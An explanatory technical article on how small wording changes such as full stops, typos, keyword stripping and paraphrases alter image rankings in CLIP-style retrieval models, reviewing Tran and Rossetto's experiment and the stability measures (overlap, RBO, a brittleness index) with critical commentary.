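# How small changes to a text query alter image rankings in CLIP and similar models

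## What is a CLIP-style encoder, and what counts as a non-semantic change to a query?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI published in 2021. It converts a text or an image into a list of numbers, and a photograph and a sentence that describes it get similar lists. Software can therefore search unlabelled pictures with an ordinary sentence by comparing the sentence's numbers with those of every picture and ranking the closest pictures first. Many later models work the same way. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) reports that the kind of training they use has become the dominant way to produce general-purpose visual representations.

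In CLIP-style image search, the order of the results depends on details of the query that a human reader would hardly notice. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 queries against about a million frames from web video, in their original wording and in altered versions. Even a full stop at the end of a query changed the list of results.

### Two encoders, one space

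A CLIP-style model consists of a text encoder and an image encoder that are trained together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the original CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Their text encoder is a Transformer, the standard network for language, with 12 layers and 63 million parameters in its base size. For the image encoder, they tried two families of network, ResNets and Vision Transformers. A fixed procedure called a tokeniser first cuts the text into short units. The text encoder processes these units between a start marker and an end marker, and its output at the end marker represents the whole text. A learned linear map brings the output of each encoder to the same number of dimensions, and the result is then scaled to length one. This final vector is the embedding of the text or image.

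For vectors of length one, the cosine of the angle between them equals their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Cosine distance is one minus that cosine, so a distance of 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

Neither encoder has access to the other's input. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) points out that two later models, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, are trained quite differently from CLIP but keep this arrangement. They still produce one vector per text and one per image, and compare the two with a single cosine similarity. A change to the query, even an added comma, can therefore affect the ranking only by changing the query's vector.

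### What the training rewards

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of the i-th image in a batch and $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

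The first fraction is the probability assigned to an image's true caption, computed from the image's cosines with all N captions. The second is the probability assigned to a caption's true image, computed from the caption's cosines with all N images. The loss falls as both probabilities approach one. Training therefore pushes a true pair's cosine above those of the wrong pairings in the same batch, but the cosine doesn't have to be high in absolute terms.

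The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the probabilities the model gives to captions. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, let training adjust it, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. If one caption's cosine with an image is 0.05 higher than another's, the model gives it about twice the probability at the starting temperature and about 148 times the probability at the cap. At the cap, a caption whose cosine is 0.15 higher than those of all 32,767 other captions gets about 99% of the probability. Training can therefore succeed while all the cosines stay within a fairly narrow range.

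*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, a widely used alternative to this loss. SigLIP classifies each possible image-text pair in the batch separately as matching or not matching. Both losses assume that a caption fits no image in the batch except its own, which Zhai and colleagues concede is usually not quite true. If two photographs in a batch both show somebody with a red umbrella in the rain, the training pushes each caption away from the other photograph, although both captions fit both photographs.

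### Two wordings never meet

Every product in the formula pairs an image with a text, so the training objective doesn't directly require two wordings of the same caption to have similar embeddings.

Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross the Gap* that when an image and two texts express the same concept, the loss can hold both texts at a cosine distance r from the image but does not include the distance between the texts. The paper says this distance can be anywhere from 0 to 2r. For cosine distance, the maximum is actually higher, 2r(2 − r) when r is below 1. If both texts have a cosine of 0.3 with the image, they could in principle lie 1.82 apart, on a scale that ends at 2. In a related analysis of the loss, *IsoCLIP* (2026) finds that the part concerning only images just keeps their vectors at length one.

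Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, object that this picture includes only one anchor, while in training each embedding has to fit many. In a space of d dimensions, an image's cosines with d texts whose embeddings are linearly independent determine the image's embedding, and therefore its distance to every other image. They work this out for images, but the same algebra applies to texts. Two wordings that had the same cosine with each of d images whose embeddings are linearly independent would have the same embedding and return the same ranking.

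The algebra is correct, and it shows that distances between texts are not arbitrary. But it does not guarantee that two wordings of the same query get similar embeddings. The loss does not require them to have equal cosines with all those images, and the exact sentence a user types has probably never occurred in the training data. When two wordings do get nearly the same embedding, that is a by-product of matching texts with images.

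CLIP's training also did little to teach the text encoder that differently worded captions can mean the same thing. Training went through the data 32 times, and each pass cut a new random square out of each image, so the image encoder saw slightly different versions of the same picture. The text encoder got the same words every time, as Fan, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites*. They had a language model write four new versions of each caption, then drew one of the five, including the original, at random during training. DeCLIP, an early variant that Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared with others in *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, replaces, swaps and deletes words in the captions. Both methods still compare each version with images. In *TULIP*, Tang, Lian and colleagues (2025) add a loss term, absent from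 plain CLIP, that directly pulls a caption and its paraphrase together.

### From query to ranking

A search system built on such a model computes an embedding for each image once and stores it. When a query arrives, the system embeds the text, scores every image by the dot product of its stored vector with the text vector, and sorts the images by score. The temperature doesn't affect the ranking, because dividing all scores by the same positive number preserves their order.

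Tran and Rossetto keep the stored vectors of the million frames fixed while they change the wording of the query, so any difference between two rankings comes from the text encoder alone.

### Three classes of perturbation

A perturbation is an edit to a query meant to leave its meaning unchanged. Tran and Rossetto sort perturbations into three classes. Lexical perturbations change characters, syntactic ones change structure, and semantic ones change word choice. The table shows them applied to one query, "a person holding a red umbrella in the rain".

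| Class | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | capitals | A PERSON HOLDING A RED UMBRELLA IN THE RAIN |
| Lexical | added full stop | a person holding a red umbrella in the rain. |
| Lexical | neighbouring key | a person holding a red umbrells in the rain |
| Lexical | two letters swapped | a person holding a red umbrlela in the rain |
| Syntactic | keywords only | person holding red umbrella rain |
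| Syntactic | nouns only | person umbrella rain |
| Syntactic | nouns only, shuffled | rain person umbrella |
| Semantic | synonyms | an individual holding a crimson umbrella in the rain |
| Semantic | paraphrase | somebody out in the rain under a red umbrella |

The last class, "semantic perturbation", is a change of wording that should preserve the meaning, although the name could be read as a change of meaning. It is therefore a non-semantic change, like the full stop and the typing error. Tran and Rossetto use "semantic" in both senses. Their abstract describes all three classes as non-semantic, while their introduction lists negation and spatial reasoning under semantic changes.

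Some edits preserve meaning much better than others. Tran and Rossetto assume that all of them do by design, which is safe for changes to capitals and full stops but doubtful for the nouns-only query. "Person umbrella rain" fits a man with a black umbrella just as well, so a system that returns him is correct. (They also call this edit "noun/adjective-only" in one place, and keeping the adjectives would preserve the colour.) The semantic edits change the meaning less, but crimson is one particular red, and somebody holding a folded umbrella in the rain fits the original query but not the paraphrase. When an edit changes the meaning, a good system should produce a somewhat different ranking, so a measurement that counts every difference as a fault will overstate the problem.

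Tran and Rossetto shuffle the words of only the stripped-down queries, because shuffling a full sentence would destroy its grammar. Reordering a full sentence can also easily change its meaning. "A black dog and a white cat" and "a black cat and a white dog" contain the same words but describe different pictures, and CLIP-style models often fail to distinguish such pairs. In a synthetic test of similar swaps, Miranda and colleagues gave CLIP two images and two captions at a time, and it matched all four correctly in 1.4% of cases. An encoder that ignored every small edit would be stable but of little use, because some small edits change the meaning. Tang and colleagues train with edits such as "5 apples" to "4 apples" as examples of small changes that should move the embedding.

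### Everyday edits and worst-case edits

People make all the edits in the table when they search, by hitting the wrong key, leaving out articles, or picking another word. Other researchers look for the edit that does the most damage. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), an algorithm changes one or two characters of a caption to bring its embedding as close as possible to that of an unrelated text. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, retrieval by ordinary CLIP models got worse with either one or two such changes. Security is part of the motive, because developers also use these models to filter datasets and detect sexual content, and an attacker benefits when a query or label gets past the filter or detector.

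Tests with ordinary typing errors and tests with deliberate attacks cannot replace each other. Replacing one of the umbrella query's 35 letters with another gives 875 possible misspellings. A typing error produces one of these more or less by accident, whereas an attack searches for the most harmful. Tran and Rossetto add that attacks tend to insert symbols and digits that hardly occur in real queries. A severe worst case is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet a changed ranking, and a model that handles ordinary typing errors well may still fail under attack. Everyday edits are the relevant ones for a search engine whose users are not trying to break it.

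### Five images and a full stop

Suppose a collection holds five images, and a user types the umbrella query once without a full stop and once with one. The scores below are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

| Image | Cosine without full stop | Rank | Cosine with full stop | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: woman with red umbrella, downpour | 0.312 | 1 | 0.309 | 2 |
| B: man with red umbrella, wet bus stop | 0.309 | 2 | 0.306 | 3 |
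| C: child with red umbrella, puddles | 0.307 | 3 | 0.310 | 1 |
| D: crowd with black umbrellas, rain | 0.281 | 4 | 0.283 | 4 |
| E: dog on a sofa | 0.104 | 5 | 0.102 | 5 |

The top two images were A and B, and are now C and A. No score changed by more than 0.003, but C passed both A and B because it had trailed them by only 0.005 and 0.002. The scores of D and E changed almost as much, but both images kept their places because no other image had a score within 0.02 of theirs.

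## How is the stability of a ranking measured?

Researchers use several measures of stability, which differ mainly in how much each part of the list counts. In the umbrella example, a full stop changed the order of the five images from A, B, C, D, E to C, A, B, D, E. Comparing only the first result shows a complete change, but comparing which images are in the top three shows no change, because A, B and C are still there.

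### Overlap and correlation

The simplest measure counts shared results. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the sets of the first k images for two wordings of a query, then

$$\text{overlap@}k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

Suppose the umbrella images belong to a much larger collection, and the original query now returns A, B, C, D, E as its top five results. The altered query returns C, A, F, B, D, so F is new to the top five.

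| k | Original query | Altered query | Images in both | Overlap@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | none | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | C, A | A | 1/2 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, A, F | A, C | 2/3 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | C, A, F, B | A, B, C | 3/4 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | C, A, F, B, D | A, B, C, D | 4/5 |

An overlap@5 of 4/5 means the edit replaced one of the top five images. The order of images within the top k doesn't affect overlap@k. Overlap@k is always 1 when k equals the size of the collection, so a value is hard to interpret without knowing k.

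Spearman's rank correlation takes in the order of the entire list. For n images, with $\delta_i$ the difference between the two ranks of image i,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. In the five-image collection, the full stop changes the ranks by 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. If the full stop had instead moved E up to third place and left A and B in the top two places, ρ would also be 0.7, even though the user would see the same two images first. In a collection of a million images, nearly all of the sum of squares comes from images unrelated to the query.

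Corsi and Urbano (2024) point out in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that Spearman's correlation also needs the same items in both lists. Rankings of the whole collection meet this requirement, but two lists of 100 results will often contain different images.

Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, combine the two measures in their Paraphrase Ranking Stability Metric. It applies to any number m of wordings of the same query and averages over all M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs of them. Write $\rho_{ij}$ for Spearman's correlation between the full rankings for wordings i and j, and $o_{ij}(k)$ for their overlap@k. The global and local versions are then

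$$\text{PRSM}_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}$$

$$\text{PRSM}_{\text{local}}(k)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i<j}o_{ij}(k)$$

With two wordings, the local version of PRSM equals overlap@k. With three, it is the average overlap of the three pairs, so overlaps of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.5, the same as three overlaps of 0.5. The average therefore doesn't show whether one wording differs from the other two or all three disagree. PRSM doesn't treat any one wording as the correct original, which suits paraphrases better than typing errors.

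### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, wanted a measure for search results that gives more weight to high ranks and works on incomplete lists with only some items in common. Their rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a weighted average of overlap@d over all depths d:

$$\text{RBO}(p)=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

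Rank-biased overlap (RBO) ranges from 0 for rankings with nothing in common to 1 for identical rankings. Its parameter p, between 0 and 1, describes an imaginary reader who looks at the first result and, after each result, continues to the next with probability p. The reader stops at depth d with probability $(1-p)p^{d-1}$, and RBO is the expected overlap between the two rankings down to the depth where the reader stops. The average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 for p = 0.9 and 100 for p = 0.99.

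For the two five-item lists in the table, with p = 0.9, the sum over the first five depths is

$$0.1\left(0+0.9\cdot\tfrac12+0.81\cdot\tfrac23+0.729\cdot\tfrac34+0.6561\cdot\tfrac45\right)\approx0.206$$

This score is low for lists that share four of five images because it leaves out the weight of depths beyond five. Even two identical lists would get only 0.410 at this point. Webber and colleagues therefore give bounds on the full RBO. The lower bound, 0.416, assumes that the lists share no further images, though the four common images still count at every greater depth. The upper bound, 0.797, assumes that the lists agree completely from depth six on. If the overlap stays at 4/5 at every greater depth, the estimate is 0.679.

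With p = 0.99, RBO could be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.98 for the same five results, so a study that uses this value needs long lists. If it summed over only the first 100 results without correction, two identical rankings would score 0.634 instead of 1. With 1,000 results, they would fall short of 1 by less than 0.0001.

Exact ties between images' scores are a smaller complication. In runs submitted to an evaluation of web search between 2009 and 2014, Corsi and Urbano found that 26% of the documents tied with another document in their list. Software that breaks these ties by document number inflates RBO, because it puts the tied documents in the same order in both rankings. CLIP-style scores are cosines with many decimal places, so exact ties should be rare, except between duplicates such as black frames in a video.

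### What instability at p = 0.99 describes

Tran and Rossetto define the instability of a query under an edit as

$$\text{Instability}=1-\text{RBO}(0.99)$$

The same p is the default in PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, the documentation of a toolkit for retrieval experiments. It has a large effect on what the number means. An image at rank 3 counts towards the overlap at depth 3 and at every greater depth, so the total weight of the first n ranks is

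$$W_n=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{\min(d,n)}{d}$$

At p = 0.99, the first 10 ranks carry about 27% of the weight and the first 100 about 85%. At p = 0.9, the first 10 carry about 86%.

If an edit leaves the first ten images unchanged but replaces everything below them, the instability is about 0.73. If an edit replaces the first ten images with images from outside the original list and changes nothing from rank 11 on, the instability is only about 0.27, even though a user who looks at one page of ten results would see none of the original images. With p = 0.9, the two values would be about 0.14 and 0.86.

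Instability measured at p = 0.99 therefore mostly reflects changes below the first page of results. That may suit a researcher who goes through hundreds of video frames, but overlap@10 is more informative for ordinary image search. Tran and Rossetto also report overlap at several depths.

### A probable misprint

The formula for RBO that Tran and Rossetto print is not the one above. Theirs is

$$(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{|A|}\frac{p^{\,k-1}}{k}\cdot\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}$$

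It divides by k and then again by the number of images that occur in either list. For two identical rankings the last fraction is 1 at every depth. Even for infinitely long lists the total is then

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is about 0.047 at p = 0.99, where it should be 1. No pair of rankings could have an instability below 0.953. But Tran and Rossetto's regression, which estimates how instability varies with the model and the type of edit, gives a baseline of 0.568. That is hardly possible if every single value lies above 0.95, so they almost certainly computed something other than what they printed.

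The simplest fix is to delete the union, which leaves exactly the formula of Webber and colleagues. Another is to delete the 1/k and keep the union. Identical rankings would then correctly score 1, but partly matching rankings would score lower than under the standard formula. If two rankings shared half their images at every depth, the instability would be 0.5 by the standard formula and 0.67 with the union. The code used for the published numbers would show which version Tran and Rossetto used. Their comparisons between models and between edits should mostly hold either way, but if they kept the union, their instability values would be too high by the standard definition.

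By the standard formula, an edit could produce the figure of 0.568 without changing the first ten results, so the figure also doesn't mean that more than half of the first page changed.

### The brittleness index

A paraphrase usually moves the query's embedding further than a full stop does, so it would be surprising if it did not also change the ranking more. Tran and Rossetto want to separate edits that change the ranking because they moved the embedding a long way from edits that change it a lot with a small movement. Their brittleness index is

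$$\mathcal{B}=\log\left(\text{Instability}\times\frac{\text{average distance between different queries}}{\text{distance between original and perturbed query}}\right)$$

Both distances are cosine distances. The average distance over all pairs of original queries is the unit of length, because some models spread their text embeddings more widely than others.

In an invented example, different queries lie 0.5 apart on average. Adding a full stop moves the embedding by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.30, so the quantity in brackets is 15 and its natural logarithm is 2.7. A paraphrase moves the embedding by 0.10 and causes an instability of 0.70, which gives 3.5 and a logarithm of 1.3. The full stop has the higher brittleness index even though the paraphrase disturbs the results more than twice as much, so a high index doesn't mean that a user would notice a difference in the results.

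The index is undefined when an edit doesn't change the embedding, because the instability and the distance are then both zero. This happens whenever an edit changes only capitalization and the model lowercases text before encoding it. Dividing by cosine distance also assumes that instability should grow in proportion to that distance, which is debatable.

### Comparing against correct answers

None of these measures takes into account which images fit the query. The usual alternative is to measure how much recall@k, the share of queries with a correct image among the top k results, drops when the perturbed queries replace the originals. *Robustness in Both Domains* reports recall under character-level attacks in this way.

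Recall and overlap can disagree. In the worked example, overlap@3 is 2/3 whether A or B is the only correct image. Recall@3 for this query falls from 1 to 0 if B is the only correct image, because B drops from second place to fourth, but it doesn't change if A is the only correct one.

*Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2017), a study of text search that predates CLIP, gives two reasons for measuring consistency separately from relevance. First, relevance judgements are expensive, particularly with thousands of query variants. Second, two lists can be equally good without sharing any results. A person looking for trustworthy newspapers might get four good ones from one wording and four different good ones from another. This difference matters to people who want to find something again but have forgotten how they phrased the search.

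Bailey and colleagues used 100 information needs for which crowd workers had written queries, with 19 to 101 distinct queries per need after spelling correction, and ran them through five search systems. For each system and need, they merged the rankings from all the queries into one central ranking. A document gets $(1-p)p^{i-1}$ points for each ranking in which it appears at rank i, and the central ranking orders documents by their total points. Consistency is the average RBO between the individual rankings and the central one, with p = 0.9. It was below 0.25 for about a quarter of the needs and above 0.5 for only about 12%.

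These values cannot be compared with Tran and Rossetto's instability because p differs, the reference ranking is merged from the rankings for every variant, and the variants are whole queries written by different people rather than small edits to one query. But Bailey and colleagues show that large differences between rankings are not unique to CLIP or even to neural networks.

This kind of measure, like overlap@k and instability, does not account for relevance. A search engine that returned the same ten images for every query would score as perfectly consistent. Without relevance judgements, these measures also cannot show whether an edit made the results better or worse.

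*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (Penha, Câmara and Hauff, 2021) measures the change in nDCG@10, a score that counts relevant documents in the first ten results and gives more weight to those ranked higher. The study altered 243 queries from two text collections with ten automatic methods. Across seven ranking systems, the altered queries lowered nDCG@10 by about 20% on average. On one of the collections, misspellings lowered it by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, paraphrases by 0.08, conversion to keywords by 0.05, and changes in word order by less than 0.01.

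The large effect of misspellings may not carry over to CLIP-style models. All the neural systems in the study only reordered 100 documents that BM25, a word-matching method, had retrieved, and a misspelled word matches almost nothing. When Penha and colleagues gave the original query to BM25 and the altered one to the neural systems, the average loss shrank from 20% to 9%.

Evaluators who use labels normally count unjudged documents as irrelevant, so an altered query that retrieves good but unjudged documents would look like a failure. Penha and colleagues checked for this and found slightly more judged documents in the top ten after the edits, so missing judgments don't explain the loss. Image search is more prone to this problem when only the image a caption was written for counts as correct.

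Every measure of stability requires edits that preserve the query's meaning. Penha and colleagues manually reviewed the keyword and paraphrase variants and discarded the bad ones. One type of variant automatically replaced a word with its first synonym in WordNet, a lexical database, and fewer than 38% of those queries passed. In one that failed, "dark energy" had become "blackness energy". Schlegel and colleagues manually checked the machine-written paraphrases for a sample of 100 captions.

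## Which small edits change CLIP's rankings most?

Dropping words from a query or rewording it changes CLIP's rankings most, while changes to capitals, punctuation and spelling usually have less effect. This is the main result of an experiment by Tran and Rossetto, published in November 2025 and accepted at MMM 2026, a multimedia research conference. They also found that the smallest edits change the ranking a lot relative to how far they move the query's embedding, so the brittleness index orders the types of edit differently.

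### Queries and video frames

Tran and Rossetto took 190 queries from TRECVID, a video search evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The queries come from its Ad-hoc Video Search task from 2016 to 2022, in which participants look for shots that match a written description. Each query describes a place, an object, an action or some combination of them.

They searched V3C1, the first of three parts of the Vimeo Creative Commons Collection. Rossetto, Schuldt and colleagues (2018), in *V3C*, built the collection from Vimeo videos of 3 to 60 minutes. They left out categories with little visual variety, such as talks, and those with a lot of animation. Software then cut every video into segments and saved one representative frame for each. V3C1 has 7,475 videos and 1,082,659 segments.

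Tran and Rossetto mistakenly give the length of V3C1 as 100 hours. Rossetto and his earlier co-authors list it as 1,000 hours and 23 minutes, which makes the average segment 3.3 seconds long, a more plausible figure than a third of a second. The number of frames is right in both papers, so the error doesn't affect the results.

Many of the queries were not written for the V3C1 videos. According to *Insights on the V3C2 Dataset* (2021), the search task had used V3C1 since 2019 and was due to use the second part of the collection in 2022, so only the queries from 2019 to 2021 were meant for V3C1. For some of the others, V3C1 may contain few good matches or none. The top results would then be weak matches with similar scores, and a small edit could easily reorder them. Tran and Rossetto don't break their results down by year, which would be a simple way to check this.

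For each of the seven models and 190 queries, they ranked the frames by similarity to the original query, which gave 1,330 reference rankings. They then edited the queries, ranked the frames again and compared the new rankings with the reference rankings.

They don't explain how they produced the synonyms and paraphrases, or whether anyone checked them. This is a weakness because an edit that changes the meaning should change the ranking, and Penha and colleagues had to throw out most of their automatic synonym replacements.

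### The seven models

Five of the models come from LAION, a non-profit that publishes large collections of image–text pairs and models trained on them. In names such as ViT-B/32, the letter after the hyphen gives the size of the image encoder (base, large or huge), and the number is the width in pixels of each square the encoder divides an image into.

| Name in the study | Image encoder | Text encoder | Main training data |
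|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-B32 | ViT-B/32 | standard CLIP type | LAION-2B, two billion English pairs |
| LAION-L14 | ViT-L/14 | standard CLIP type | LAION-2B |
| LAION-L14-400M | ViT-L/14 | standard CLIP type | a subset of 400 million pairs |
| LAION-H14 | ViT-H/14 | standard CLIP type | LAION-2B |
| LAION5B | ViT-B/32 | XLM-RoBERTa, multilingual | LAION-5B |
| FARE2-H14 | ViT-H/14 | standard CLIP type, fine-tuned on character edits | LAION-2B before fine-tuning |
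| EVA02-L14 | EVA02 ViT-L/14 | Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters | about 60 million pairs for fine-tuning |

Tran and Rossetto write that all the models were trained on LAION-2B or a subset of it, but their own table lists LAION-5B for the multilingual model. LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/32 xlm roberta base* confirms that it was LAION-5B. They also describe LAION-L14-400M in the table as "likely lighter/faster", which is probably wrong. It has the same architecture as LAION-L14 and differs in its training data, so it should be no lighter or faster to run.

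FARE2-H14 is short for the checkpoint ViT-H-14_rho50_k1_constrained_FARE2. The settings in the name match those in *Robustness in Both Domains*, where "k1" means training changes one character of a caption at a time, and "rho50" means the search for a harmful change tries 50 positions and then 50 characters. "Constrained" rules out changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, training could teach the encoder to treat "cat" and "car" as the same.

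The "FARE2" in the name refers to the image encoder. A sister model, LEAF-CLIP's *OpenCLIP-ViT-H-FARE2*, was made by fine-tuning LAION-H14's image encoder to withstand small changes to pixels, according to its model card. FARE2-H14 therefore probably differs from LAION-H14 in both encoders, although Tran and Rossetto mention only the character edits.

The name EVA02-L14 also describes the model's image encoder. According to Microsoft's *LLM2CLIP* model card, the text encoder is a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a large language model, fine-tuned on captions. It has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the text encoder in the original base-size CLIP.

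These differences limit what the comparison can show. Comparing LAION-L14 with LAION-L14-400M isolates the effect of training data fairly well, and comparing LAION-B32, LAION-L14 and LAION-H14 does the same for size. No similar comparison is available for the multilingual model or EVA02-L14. If EVA02-L14 is more stable than LAION-L14, the reason could be its language model, its training data or its image encoder.

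### How far each class of edit changes the results

Lexical edits change the rankings least. Tran and Rossetto tested changes in case and punctuation, mistyped keys and swapped letters, and all of them kept a relatively high overlap with the original results. The overlap should arguably be close to 1, particularly for a full stop at the end of the query, but it was lower.

Changing the case of a query has no effect on the rankings of most models, because they convert text to lower case before encoding it. This stability doesn't mean that their encoders have learned to ignore capitals. Tran and Rossetto name case, along with punctuation, as one of the edits to which CLIP overreacts most, but their finding about case can only come from the minority of models that keep capitals.

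Syntactic edits, which imitate people who type only the main words of what they are looking for, lowered the overlap considerably. Cutting the query down to its keywords or nouns caused most of the drop, and shuffling the remaining words had a smaller effect. Tran and Rossetto conclude that CLIP often treats a query as an unordered bag of words, but that removing modifiers and function words disrupts the ranking.

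The finding about word order is less certain than it looks, because Tran and Rossetto compared every edited query with the original one. For example, the keyword query and its shuffled version could each return five of the original top ten images, giving both an overlap@10 of 0.5. If they return the same five, shuffling may have changed nothing, but if they return two entirely different sets of five, their top tens may have no images in common. Measuring the effect of shuffling would require comparing the shuffled keywords with the unshuffled ones. The result is also weak evidence about word order in full sentences, which Tran and Rossetto didn't shuffle.

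Synonyms and paraphrases led to very low overlap. This is probably the most worrying of the three classes for image search, because people who want the same picture seldom describe it in the same words. It is also the class where it matters most whether the edits preserved the meaning.

Tran and Rossetto found that the overlap between result lists rose with list length for all edits. Substantial differences remained in the first ten or so results, which they consider the critical part for a search system.

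### What the regression adds

Tran and Rossetto also fitted a mixed-effects regression to the instability values. This method estimates the effects of several factors at once and allows for the fact that measurements from the same group, such as the same query, tend to be similar. They don't print the equation, but a typical version would be

$$I_{qme}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_{c(e)}+u_q+\varepsilon_{qme}$$

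Here $I_{qme}$ is the instability of query $q$ in model $m$ under edit $e$, $\mu$ is the baseline, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the model, and $\beta_{c(e)}$ is the effect of the edit's class. The term $u_q$ accounts for some queries being easier to disturb than others, and $\varepsilon_{qme}$ is the residual.

The class effects were strongest for syntactic and semantic edits, which agrees with the overlap curves. The baseline of 0.568 is the estimate for one model and one class if Tran and Rossetto used that combination as the reference. If they made the effects sum to zero, it is an average over models and classes. The symbol μ suggests an average, but this is a guess.

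They add that the baseline differs from zero with a p-value far below 0.001. This isn't very informative, since instability can't be negative and will average above zero if any edits change the rankings. Effect sizes would be more useful, but the text doesn't include the coefficients for the classes or the models.

### Why the smallest edits have the highest brittleness index

Lexical edits score worst on the brittleness index, even though they cause the least instability, because they move the query's embedding far less than other edits do. Tran and Rossetto found a strong positive correlation between instability and the distance the embedding moves, and the larger distances explain much of the instability caused by syntactic and semantic edits.

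They interpret the high index of lexical edits as an overreaction to trivial changes. However, part of this result follows from the choice of cosine distance. If θ is the angle between the original and the edited query, measured in radians, then for small angles the cosine distance d and the largest possible change in an image's score are

$$d=1-\cos\theta\approx\frac{\theta^2}{2},\qquad \text{largest score change}=2\sin\frac{\theta}{2}\approx\theta\approx\sqrt{2d}$$

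Quadrupling the distance only about doubles how much the scores can change. In the earlier invented example, the full stop moved the embedding by 0.01, caused an instability of 0.30 and had a brittleness index of 2.7. If instability grows in proportion to the changes in score, as it might for small edits, an edit that moved the embedding by 0.04 would cause an instability of 0.60 but have an index of only 2.0.

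An encoder that treated all edits alike would therefore still get its highest index for the smallest ones. Instability also can't exceed 1, so it levels off for large edits, which lowers their index further. The index alone doesn't show that adding a full stop disrupts rankings more than a paraphrase that moves the embedding equally far.

A better test would compare lexical and semantic edits at the same distance. Tran and Rossetto come close by plotting instability against distance for a sample of the edited queries, but they fit one curve per model rather than one per class of edit. If punctuation edits caused more instability than paraphrases at the same distance, that would be good evidence that CLIP overreacts to punctuation in particular.

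The simpler observation doesn't depend on the index. A full stop changes the results, and a user has no reason to expect that.

### Which models are most stable

EVA02-L14 and FARE2-H14 had the lowest instability overall and were significantly more stable than the other models in the regression. They also had the highest overlap under lexical edits. Tran and Rossetto consider this consistent with how both models were trained, which was to be robust against such edits.

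This explanation is sound for FARE2-H14, whose text encoder was trained on captions with a changed character, but it fits EVA02-L14 less well. *LLM2CLIP* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes training the language model to match two captions of the same image before it replaces CLIP's text encoder, but doesn't mention misspelled captions. The stability of EVA02-L14 under typing errors is more likely a by-product of the language model or of the caption training.

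The caption training resembles a semantic edit, since two captions of one image are often close to paraphrases. Synonyms and paraphrases affected EVA02-L14 less than any other model, but it did consistently poorly when Tran and Rossetto cut queries down to keywords or nouns. Its good overall score therefore depends on how many edits of each class went into the total. EVA02-L14 could be a bad choice for a search engine whose users mostly type two or three keywords. A regression with a single coefficient per model, like the equation above, would hide this weakness.

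Tran and Rossetto argue that a model with low instability and high brittleness is especially vulnerable to typing errors and changes of case. But this combination may be harmless. Take two invented models:

| | Distance moved, as a share of the average distance between queries | Instability | Brittleness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Model Y | 0.005 | 0.15 | 3.4 |

The edit moves Y's embedding a quarter as far as the other model's and causes half the instability, as the square-root relation predicts if both models respond to a given shift in the same way. Y is better for the user, yet it has the higher index. A model can have a high index and low instability simply because small edits barely move its text embeddings. The distances for each model would show whether this is so, but Tran and Rossetto don't give them in the text.

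The rankings of EVA02-L14 and FARE2-H14 seem to change less for a given shift of the query. Both models have low instability and a low index, whereas by the same relation, a smaller movement of the embedding alone would have raised the index. This fits Tran and Rossetto's finding that the slope of instability against distance differs between models.

The image encoder could also be the cause, because the number of images that change places after a given shift depends partly on how close together the image scores are. Both models have image encoders that differ, or probably differ, from those of the LAION models. Pairing the text encoder of FARE2-H14 with the image encoder of LAION-H14 could separate the effects of the two encoders. This should work reasonably well because the text encoder was trained to keep its embeddings close to the original ones.

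Tran and Rossetto conclude that robustness does not depend only on scale. This is plausible, since the two models that stand out also differ from the rest in their training. But the text gives no figures for the three LAION models of different sizes, so it is hard to tell how much scale contributes.

### English queries and unjudged results

Tran and Rossetto used only English queries so that they could include more models. They see no reason to think the problem is limited to English, but they didn't test other languages. The lack of testing matters most for LAION5B, whose multilingual encoder might be less stable in languages with less training data.

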